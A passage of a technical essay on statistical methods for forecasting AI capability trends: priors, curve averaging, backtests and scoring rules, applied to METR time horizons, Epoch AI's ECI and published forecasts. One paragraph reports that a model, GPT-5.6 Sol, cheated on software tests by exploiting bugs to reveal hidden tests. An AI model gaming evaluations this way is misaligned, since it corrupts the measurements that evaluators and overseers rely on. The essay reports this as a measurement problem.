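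Simulating the past can also expose errors in the code. When titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards, the results implied that AI tools had slowed researchers down in earlier years. That was impossible under the model's definitions, and the interpolation bug caused it. The AI Futures Project wrote that it would have noticed the bug if it had run this test before publishing.

After fitting, the forecaster compares each posterior with its prior. A useful summary is the share of the prior variance that the data removed:

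1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

In the normal example, this equals the weight on the data, which is 98% for the weak prior and 28% for the strong one. A value near zero means the forecast repeats the prior. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, for example, the data barely moved the date of infinite ability. The forecaster should make the comparison separately for each parameter, because thousands of test results can determine today's ability precisely but leave the curvature of the trend unknown.

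The next step is to refit the model under competing priors that informed people hold. For the horizon trend, the forecast could be reported once with a 5% prior probability of superexponential growth and once with 45%. Davidson similarly reports a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, along with the range of 1% to 18% that other plausible inputs produce. Readers can ignore the choice of prior if the forecasts differ little, but if they differ a lot, the range is more informative than any single interval.

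Finally, the forecaster looks for conflict between the prior and the data. For a normal prior, the distance between them in standard errors is

z = |ĝ − m| / √(s₀² + s²)

In the ECI example, z is 0.4 for the weak prior, 1.1 for the moderate and 2.0 for the strong. If the strong prior were right, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (own calculations). The posterior of 9.4 is then a compromise between the prior and the data, which probably describe different processes, and its narrow interval does not show that they disagree. Finding out why they differ is better than accepting the average. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student-t distribution, also helps because it has less influence when the data lie far from its centre.

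Changing a prior because it conflicts with the data is another way of counting the data twice, since they then inform both the prior and the update. A forecaster who does this should also report the result from the original prior.

### Averaging over growth curves

When several curves fit the record, the forecaster can average over them:

weight of curve k ∝ prior weight of curve k × probability of the data under curve k

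forecast = Σ (weight of curve k) × (forecast distribution from curve k)

The probability of the data here is an average over all parameter values that the prior allows, not the value at the best fit. This average favours simple curves, because a flexible curve spreads its probability over many histories that didn't happen. The BIC weights in the comparison of trend breaks used a rough approximation of this average.

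The average also depends on how wide the priors are within each curve. If a forecaster allows a bend at any time in ten years, instead of only in the two years supported by the data, the best-fitting bent line stays the same, but its weight relative to a straight line falls to about a fifth (own calculation). Default priors that seem harmless for estimating a slope can therefore distort the weights. Korenblit's weighting by left-out results, known as stacking, avoids this problem, but those results provide little evidence about which curve will hold in later years.

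When the record is short, the final weights stay close to the prior weights. Suppose that new horizons are 1.5 times as probable under superexponential growth as under exponential growth. A forecaster who initially gave superexponential growth a 5% probability would move to 7%, and one who gave it 45% would move to 55%. The data would have to be 19 times as probable under superexponential growth to bring the first forecaster to even odds (own calculations).

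As with the trend shapes for the ECI, the forecast should keep the curves separate until the end. In the earlier example, the starting horizon is 16 hours, the first doubling takes four months and d is either 1 or 0.92. The exponential trend reaches a horizon of 125 working years after about 56 months, and the superexponential trend reaches it after about 34. If those two curves were exact, the chance of reaching that horizon within four years would be the weight on the superexponential curve, which is 5% for one forecaster and 45% for the other. Averaging the dates with a 45% weight on the superexponential curve would give 46 months, which neither curve predicts (own calculations).

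Any curve missing from the list has a weight of zero. Davidson's central weights are 10% on AGI being impossible and 30% on each of his three kinds of trial. Lifland adjusts the output of the AI Futures Project's model by hand. He moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, largely because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Such adjustments are subjective, but publishing them beside the unadjusted forecast lets readers see how much of the result comes from the fitted curves.

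## Testing methods on held-out data and past forecasts

As Moss's four trends showed, a close fit to past scores doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A harder test is to compare forecasts with scores that the method was not fitted to. Forecasters can apply the method at a series of past dates, using only the scores available at each date, or they can check forecasts that people published before anyone knew the outcome.

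### The expanding-window test

An expanding-window test replays the past in five steps:

1. Choose a first cut-off date that leaves enough earlier models to fit every method under comparison.
2. Fit each method using only what a forecaster could have known on that date.
3. Forecast the scores over a fixed distance, such as the next six months, and record the errors.
4. Move the cut-off forward by one model, refit everything and forecast again, until the data run out.
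5. Average each method's errors over all the cut-offs.

Keeping later information out of the second step is difficult. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so the current score of a 2024 model depends partly on results from 2026. A strict test would refit the index at every cut-off or use the edition published at the time. Models released on the same day should also stay on the same side of the cut-off, because much about one can be inferred from the other. METR's leave-one-family-out test is based on the same reasoning.

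Ordinary cross-validation removes points at random, which makes the test too easy for a trend. Most of the removed points have neighbours on both sides, so the method only has to fill a gap, using data that already reflect any later change in the process. Random removal also fails to show how poorly flexible curves extrapolate. Suppose twelve evenly spaced scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ. When predicting a missing score in the middle, a fitted line has a typical error of 1.04σ and a fitted quadratic 1.09σ. Six steps beyond the last score, the errors are 1.42σ and 3.59σ (own calculations).

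### Scoring points, intervals and distributions

For single-number forecasts, the usual measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It penalises one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same total. For time horizons, the error should be measured in doublings. A forecast of 8 hours misses an outcome of 12 hours by about 0.6 doublings, and a forecast of 8 minutes misses an outcome of 12 minutes by the same amount.

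The interval score rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. For an interval from L to U with stated coverage 1 − α, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if the outcome falls outside)

Lower is better. For a 95% interval, each point of distance outside costs 40 points of width.

Two scores judge a whole distribution. The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the outcome y. It becomes infinite if the forecast gave the outcome no chance at all, as resampling does for any gain larger than those on its list. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is more forgiving:

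CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast lies from the outcome, and the second adjusts for the forecast's spread. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The interval score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS are all proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

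The earlier pair of straight-line ECI forecasts for November 2026 illustrates the scores. They were 162 (152 to 171) from all 17 records and 170 (165 to 176) from those since April 2024, and the outcome was 174 (own calculations, treating both forecasts as normal distributions):

| Score (lower is better) | All 17 records | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 12 | 4 |
| Interval score | 139 | 11 |
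| Logarithmic score | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| CRPS | 9.3 | 2.6 |

The shorter record wins on every score, but this is one outcome. A single surprise in the other direction could have reversed the ranking.

### What ten forecasts can say about 90% coverage

Suppose a method gives 90% intervals and nine of ten outcomes fall inside them. If the ten forecasts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the method's true coverage runs from 55% to nearly 100%. A method with true coverage of 70% would have at least nine of ten outcomes fall inside its intervals about 15% of the time (own calculations).

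When ten forecasts are made a month apart and each covers the next six months, neighbouring forecasts share five of their six months, so one unexpected release can put several outcomes outside their intervals at once. If monthly surprises are independent and normally distributed, these ten forecasts provide about as much information about coverage as four independent ones. Four independent outcomes would all fall inside their intervals 66% of the time if true coverage were 90%, and still 24% of the time if it were 70% (own calculations).

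A forecaster needs about 70 independent forecasts to distinguish 90% coverage from 80% with the usual error rates. Collecting that many six-month forecasts without overlap would take 35 years (own calculation). Backtests of AI trends can therefore show that a method's intervals are much too narrow, but not that its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Most published comparisons score only the central forecast.

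### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough expanding-window test of AI trends so far is a comparison that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the series back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite
- a mathematics index, built from answers to single questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME competition and the MathArena collection
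- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which the AI model has to write code

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others |
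| Piecewise line | one line or a line with one break, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at time t₀. METR's horizons were already expressed as logarithms, so the single line represents exponential growth in horizons, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth.

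Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. Three use the counting rules described earlier, based on record-setters, named releases (here from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and the daily best. The fourth draws straight lines between records and takes a value from them for each day, which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Forecasting tests need to use these values carefully, because the value for a day between two records depends on the second record, which a forecaster on that day would not have seen.

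The first cut-offs were January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. For each cut-off, Epoch AI calculated the RMSE for the next point and for all points within the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main distance before looking at the results, so it could not pick the distance that gave the most favourable ones.

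The reasoning split had the lowest error on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

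The single line performed best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML rewards different skills, because a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI tested how secure each win was by dropping one release at a time, or a tenth of the days for the daily series, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 releases or fewer, one trial is at least 5% of the total, so a curve joins if it beats the original winner in just one trial. Epoch AI describes the procedure as approximate and not a formal test.

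The check shows whether a win depends on one model, but not whether it depends on one event, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which all four series include. Only two to four separate six-month periods fit between the first cut-offs and publication on each measure (own calculation). The three wins also share many models, so they provide much less evidence than three wins in unrelated periods would.

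### Choosing the split in advance

In an expanding-window test, the fitting procedure uses only earlier scores, but the person choosing the candidate curves can still see the later ones. Epoch AI chose its eight candidates in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had mattered. In September 2024, a forecaster could have known that o1-preview used a new training method, but not that models trained this way would need a separate trend line. Epoch AI also notes that the split between reasoning models and others is imprecise, since developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months.

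Even a forecaster who made the right guess would have had very little data at first. The table replays four forecasts on the ECI, using the best model from each release date since GPT-4. Each forecast is for the last record set within the next six months (own calculations, from one 2026 edition of the scores):

| Forecast made after | Record at the time | Single line | Separate reasoning line | Outcome |
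|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 153.8 | 147.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 149.0 | 154.6 | 150.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 154.5 | 157.4 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | 158.0 | 159.0 | 161.3 |

In December 2024, the reasoning line passes through just two points and overshoots by 6.3. The single line undershoots by 6.5, and its forecast is below the record at the time. Over all four forecasts, the RMSE is 4.0 for the reasoning line, 3.8 for the single line and 5.3 for predicting no change. The reasoning line does better only in the last forecast, when it has nine points.

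Four partly overlapping forecasts don't overturn Epoch AI's ranking, which comes from many more cut-offs and a series that starts a year earlier. But they suggest that choosing the split early would have helped less than its eventual success implies. A fairer test would set a general rule in advance, such as starting a new trend line whenever a developer announces a new training method, and apply it to every such announcement, including those that had little effect.

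Ho and colleagues tested their method on past data by extending the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, just before o1-preview, a cut-off they call maximally pessimistic. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Such a small error from an unfavorable starting point is encouraging for linear extrapolation over a year, but the test used only one cut-off.

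Their forecast of 4.4 units for October 2028 can't be scored yet, but progress so far has been faster than it predicted. On the current ECI scale, their line is at about 167 in November 2026, while the best score is 174, which is about seven months ahead (own calculation). They translate the 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of clock time, since by their formula 4.4 units correspond to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 clock weeks but 48 working weeks of 40 hours (own calculation). Anyone who scores the forecast in 2028 will have to settle which kind of week to use.

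### Benchmark forecasts for the start of 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a backtest to choose a method and then published forecasts that others could check. They compared six methods of predicting a benchmark score from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two predict the score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with a sigmoid.

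One of these general measures was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but a rating is meaningful only relative to those of the other models in the pool.

The data were 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, divided by release date into four groups of about equal size. The researchers fitted each route to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models at the frontier. When computing the principal component, they used only data from before each cut-off and left out the benchmark they were predicting. The average RMSEs, in percentage points, were:

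| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted benchmark scores better than compute whenever the route included an intermediate measure. This is convenient because release dates are public and compute often isn't. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both better algorithms and growing compute. But each test group had few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 is weak evidence for one route over the other. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best route, from date to Elo to benchmark, because most frontier models had Elo ratings.

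They then applied it to three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified for coding, Cybench for hacking, and RE-Bench for AI research, where a score of 1 marks expert level. The backtest had used other kinds of benchmark, mostly sets of questions, so it didn't test this step. One set of forecasts assumes a simple agent with basic tools and at most 50 messages, and the other assumes the best publicly reported agent software.

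| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in early February |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Faster progress in 2025 than a separate group of forecasters expected |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | Slower progress in 2025 than two of those forecasters expected |

The SWE-bench forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. That is three to four months of progress at the forecast's pace, which would reach 90% around March 2026 (own calculation). Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their data came mostly from before reasoning models. Their sigmoid assumes a perfect score is possible, but Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can lower the real ceiling. The 54% forecast has no directly comparable result,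 because published scores rarely come from such a limited agent.

The evidence on the other two benchmarks shows only whether progress was faster or slower than some forecasts, not how far 66% or 0.73 was from the actual result. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a forecasting survey from the year before. Cybench scores rose faster than the survey's combined forecast, while two participants did worst on RE-Bench because they expected faster progress than occurred.

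The stated uncertainty differs greatly between benchmarks. The 95% interval for when an agent would reach expert level on RE-Bench runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help anyone plan.

### A sigmoid that had already turned

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid directly to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

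Ge and colleagues judged the curves by their average squared error on the same data used to fit them. This was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they measured errors in minutes rather than logarithms, so the scores depend almost entirely on the newest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-3.5's horizon at about 30 seconds. An error of 10% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 15 times as much to the total squared error as a tenfold overestimate for GPT-3.5 (own calculation). METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, so it was bound to do worse on this score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that testing only on the fitted data is a key limitation.

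METR rejects logistic trends for a different reason. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so when the data cover only that part, small changes in them can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed curve, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base(d) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(d))

Here d is the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. With a sigmoid for each technology, the base part reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The idea is that each new technology takes over as the previous one levels off, so growth looks exponential until the breakthroughs stop.

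They prove a simplified version for a product of sigmoids whose inflection points come one after another. The logarithm of that product can only grow more slowly over time, because each factor contributes less as it approaches its ceiling. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, so the simplified version can't describe them. The fitted curve can describe them only because its reasoning component starts partway through.

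The single sigmoid has failed against METR's later measurements. It turns around June 2025, when measured horizons were a little over an hour and a half. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling when it turns, so the implied ceiling is somewhat more than three hours (own estimate). METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The newer task suite gives higher values for long horizons, but a rough conversion of 16 hours to the old suite still gives about nine (own calculation), well above the ceiling.

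The two-technology curve is harder to judge because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. With horizons doubling every seven months, that exponential would have reached only about four and a half hours on the old suite by April 2026 (own calculation). So both curves were too low, and the measurements up to then don't show which has the better shape.

After July, the Time Horizon 1.1 suite could no longer separate competing forecasts. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs to reveal hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. That range spans over four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days (own calculation). With a range that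 wide, a forecaster could count almost any prediction as correct.

METR's November 2026 update includes longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, it found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. This is evidence against an early plateau on tasks that a computer can check. But dating a change in the trend would require measuring several models from before and after July on the new suite.

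### Predicting one horizon from other benchmarks

METR often takes weeks to measure a model, so forecasters try to predict the result from benchmark scores that are available sooner. In February 2026, one forecaster tried this for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, refitted it on ten hard reasoning and agent benchmarks, and regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the resulting ability scores. The regression used eight models from 2025 and gave more weight to the stronger ones.

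The method reproduced the time horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but it had been fitted to data that included both models. For the new models, it placed Opus 4.6 far above GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly because Opus had an exceptional score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster distrusted this, since developers tend to publish the benchmarks they do best on, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. The average answer in a poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers was 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex.

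Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. A refit that included them made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, look harder. This reversed the predicted order, putting GPT-5.3-Codex slightly above Opus 4.6, although neither model's own scores had changed. An interval based only on the scatter around the regression line would have missed this uncertainty, because it treats each model's ability as known.

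METR's estimates supported the original order, with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for Codex. However, the Opus estimate was unstable. The news site Aigazine reported an initial estimate of about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, before METR corrected its code. Lee gives the later interval as 5 to 66 hours.

The guess of 8.7 hours for Opus is 0.7 doublings below METR's first estimate and 0.5 below the corrected one, but it nearly matches the 8 hours 20 minutes given by METR's common-slope method (own calculations). Forecasters should state in advance which version of METR's estimate will count. A forecast of the published figure also needs an interval wide enough to include METR's measurement error.

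### A panel's forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, respondents predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

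| Group | Median forecast, end of 2026 | Doubling time implied (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| General public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median forecast was below this new record and so already too low. The other two medians were at most 13% above it, with more than seven months left. If the record doubled every 131 days, it would pass both within about three and a half weeks (own calculation).

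The experts and superforecasters had in effect extended METR's original seven-month doubling trend, although METR's estimates since 2023 already showed much faster growth. Their caution could have been reasonable if they expected growth to return to the longer-term trend. The medians don't show how much probability they gave to a rise as fast as the one in May, so nobody can calculate the coverage of their forecasts from these figures.

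In the same survey, the median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Starting from Mythos Preview, a seven-month doubling time would bring the horizon to eight hours in early 2027 (own calculation). To check these forecasts, METR will need enough long tasks to measure high success rates on eight-hour tasks, and forecasters will need to agree on whether results from its revised suite count.

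Individual forecasters have also struggled to correct for their past errors. One forecaster judged their 2025 benchmark forecasts somewhat too optimistic and then predicted an ECI of 169 for the end of 2026, which implied slowing progress. By November the best score was already 174.

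## One forecast made three ways

Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, held the record for METR's 50% horizon at the time. Using data up to that date, a forecaster can use a straight line, resampled gains or a normal model with a prior to predict the horizon of a record-setting model released on 5 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that day, and METR measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

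### The data

METR corrected its code in March 2026, so the forecast and the outcome should both use values from after the correction. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, lists such values for 19 models on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Eleven of them set a record by 24 November 2025 (gains and waits are own calculations):

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | Gain, doublings | Wait, days |
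|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 4.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7.0 | 0.81 | 426 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.70 | 38 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 20.3 | 0.83 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | 20.5 | 0.01 | 40 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 38.8 | 0.92 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60.4 | 0.64 | 81 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 119.7 | 0.99 | 51 |
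| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 203.0 | 0.76 | 113 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 224.3 | 0.14 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 293.0 | 0.39 | 6 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus tied with GPT-4 at 4.0 minutes, so they don't count as records.

Mixing figures from before and after the correction would change the size of the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The gain is 1.4 doublings with both values from before the correction, which are 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in METR's January table and 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6 according to Wikipedia's *METR*. It is 1.3 with both values from after the correction, and 1.2 with the January value for Opus 4.5 and the corrected value for Opus 4.6. In every case it is larger than the last three gains in the January table, which has no entry for Gemini 3 Pro. Those gains were about 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 doublings (own calculations).

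Nobody had the corrected values in November 2025. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December, using the old task suite. The exercise therefore compares the methods on the same clean data, but a real forecaster would have had a harder job.

### A straight line

Let t be the time in years since GPT-4's release. Least squares on the eleven records gives

log₂(horizon in minutes) = 0.83 + 2.60t

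which means a doubling every 141 days. On 5 February 2026, t is 2.90, and the line gives 8.37, or 5 hours 30 minutes (own calculations, as are the other forecasts here).

The records scatter around the line with a standard deviation s of 0.69 doublings. The standard error of a new score is larger, because the line's level and slope are uncertain too:

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here t* is the target date and t̄ is the average date of the n records. The formula gives 0.79 doublings. For an 80% interval with eleven points, the forecaster multiplies 0.79 by 1.38, which gives a range of 2.6 to 11.8 hours.

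The line's forecast is only 37 minutes longer than the horizon Opus 4.5 had already reached. It is this short because GPT-4 accounts for more than half of the spread in dates that determines the slope, and slow progress in the year after GPT-4's release flattens the line. With GPT-4 left out of the fit, the horizon doubles every 107 days, and the forecast rises to 8 hours 51 minutes, with an 80% interval of 5.8 to 13.4 hours.

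A forecaster in November 2025 would have had some reason to start the trend in 2024, because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. But removing one model out of eleven raises the forecast by 60%, and neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about whether to remove it.

### Resampled gains

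The simplest version assumes that the target model will be the next to set a record and treats its gain as a random draw from the ten in the table. The median gain is 0.73 doublings, which takes Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to 8 hours 7 minutes. The smallest and largest gains give a range of 4.9 to 9.7 hours, which has an 82% chance of containing the next record if gains are exchangeable.

That version doesn't account for the time between the two releases. Five of the ten past waits were shorter than those 73 days, so another model could easily set a record in between. To allow for this, the forecaster can draw gains together with their waits until the next wait would bring the total past 73 days, then add one more gain for the target model, which is assumed to set a record.

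The median becomes 8 hours 47 minutes, and the 80% interval runs from 5.4 to 16.5 hours. The upper limit rises much more than the median because some simulated histories contain two or three records.

GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, set the one record in between, at 352 minutes. The gain from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 was 1.03 doublings, still slightly above the largest gain on the list. But a forecaster who had known that two records were coming would not have found the total rise unusual, because two random draws from the list add up to at least that much 52% of the time.

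Exchangeability is doubtful here regardless of dates, because resampling uses all ten gains to forecast what happens above five hours, and four of them lie entirely between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in that range hardly get harder for AI models as they get longer.

### A normal model with a prior

The third forecast gives the growth rate a normal prior, taken from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* without using later models. The paper reports a seven-month doubling time, or 1.7 doublings a year, and a possible four-month doubling time in 2024, or 3.0 doublings a year. Placing these rates one standard deviation below and above the mean gives a prior of 2.36 ± 0.64 doublings a year.

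To avoid counting any model twice, the forecaster updates this prior only on the four records released after METR had published that trend, from o3 to Opus 4.5. Assume that scores scatter around the trend by 0.36 doublings, as they do around the line without GPT-4. The steps are:

1. A line through the four records rises by 1.79 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.72.
2. The normal update gives this slope a weight of 0.64² / (0.64² + 0.72²) = 44%.
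3. The posterior growth rate is 0.44 × 1.79 + 0.56 × 2.36 = 2.11 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.48.
4. The four records have a geometric mean of 200 minutes and an average date of about 1 September 2025. The 157 days from then to 5 February add 0.91 doublings, which gives 6 hours 15 minutes.
5. The scatter of the new score, the error in the average level and the uncertain growth rate combine to a standard deviation of 0.45 doublings. The 80% interval runs from 4.2 to 9.3 hours.

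Without the prior, the same four records would give 5.7 hours. Setting the prior's mean to the seven-month rate gives 5.6 hours, and setting it to the four-month rate gives 6.9 hours. The choice of prior makes little difference over such a short period. The forecast is low mainly because the calculation starts at the average date, five months before the target, from a level well below Opus 4.5's, and applies 2.11 doublings a year from there.

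### The result, and a second model from the same day

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. Donahue lists it at 349.5 minutes, or 5 hours 50 minutes, just below GPT-5.2's record. It wasn't the target, but it was a leading company's new model on the right date. The table gives each method's error in doublings for both models, with a plus sign where the measured horizon was above the forecast (own calculations):

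| Method | Forecast | 80% interval | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-4 | 5h 30m | 2.6 to 11.8 h | +1.12 | +0.08 |
| Line from GPT-4o | 8h 51m | 5.8 to 13.4 h | +0.44 | −0.60 |
| One resampled gain | 8h 7m | 4.9 to 9.7 h (82%) | +0.56 | −0.48 |
| Resampled gains and waits | 8h 47m | 5.4 to 16.5 h | +0.45 | −0.59 |
| Normal model with prior | 6h 15m | 4.2 to 9.3 h | +0.94 | −0.10 |

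For Opus 4.6, the line from GPT-4o comes closest and the line from GPT-4 is furthest off. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the order of all five is reversed. One outcome illustrates how the methods work, but it isn't enough to rank them.

The measured value is also too uncertain to show which forecast is most accurate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours 19 minutes to 65 hours 50 minutes and contains all five central forecasts. Three of the five forecasts have 80% intervals that exclude the published figure of 11 hours 59 minutes. All five intervals would contain the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR found when it left out the public tasks, but that comparison is slightly unfair because leaving them out would also change the earlier records a little.

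### When a prior helps

A single forecast can't show whether using a prior was a good idea, but we can calculate when a prior helps on average. Let μ be the true average gain per record, and let single gains vary around it with variance s². The average of n independent gains then estimates μ with an expected squared error of v = s²/n.

Now add a normal prior with variance t² whose mean is wrong by d. The weight on the data is w = t² / (t² + v), and the expected squared error becomes

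w²v + (1 − w)²d²

The first term is smaller than v, because the prior reduces the influence of chance in the data. The second is the bias that the prior brings in. The prior helps when the sum is below v. Moving w²v to the other side and dividing by 1 − w gives

(1 − w)d² < (1 + w)v

and putting in the formula for w gives

d² < 2t² + s²/n

A forecast of the next gain has the extra variance s² with or without the prior, so the condition stays the same.

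The ten METR gains have a standard deviation of 0.33 doublings. The table uses that value for s and gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.15. The middle columns show the typical (root mean square) error in the estimated average gain, in doublings per record (own calculations):

| Gains | No prior | Prior mean correct | Prior wrong by 0.2 | Prior wrong by 0.3 | Prior helps if wrong by less than |
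|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.199 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.096 | 0.120 | 0.236 |
| 30 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.221 |

With three gains, a prior with the correct mean improves the forecast about as much as 17 additional gains would, but with thirty it makes little difference. The prior can also be further off and still help when the record is short, because a forecast made from so few gains alone is poor.

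Real priors can easily fail the test. METR's records arrived 99 days apart on average, so a seven-month doubling time implies 0.46 doublings per record and a four-month one implies 0.81. A forecaster who centred this prior on one rate when the other was correct would be wrong by 0.35 doublings per record, which is too large an error to pass the test in any row of the table.

Nobody knows d when making the forecast, so the condition can't be used to check a particular prior, but it does show why the stated width t matters. If t is accurate, d² averages t², which is always below the square of the limit, so the prior helps on average. Assuming the prior's errors are normally distributed, it still does harm in about 6% of cases with three gains, 12% with ten and 14% with thirty. Harm is more likely when an overconfident forecaster sets t too low. For example, cutting t to 0.05 lowers the limit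 for ten gains from 0.236 to 0.126 without reducing the prior's actual error.

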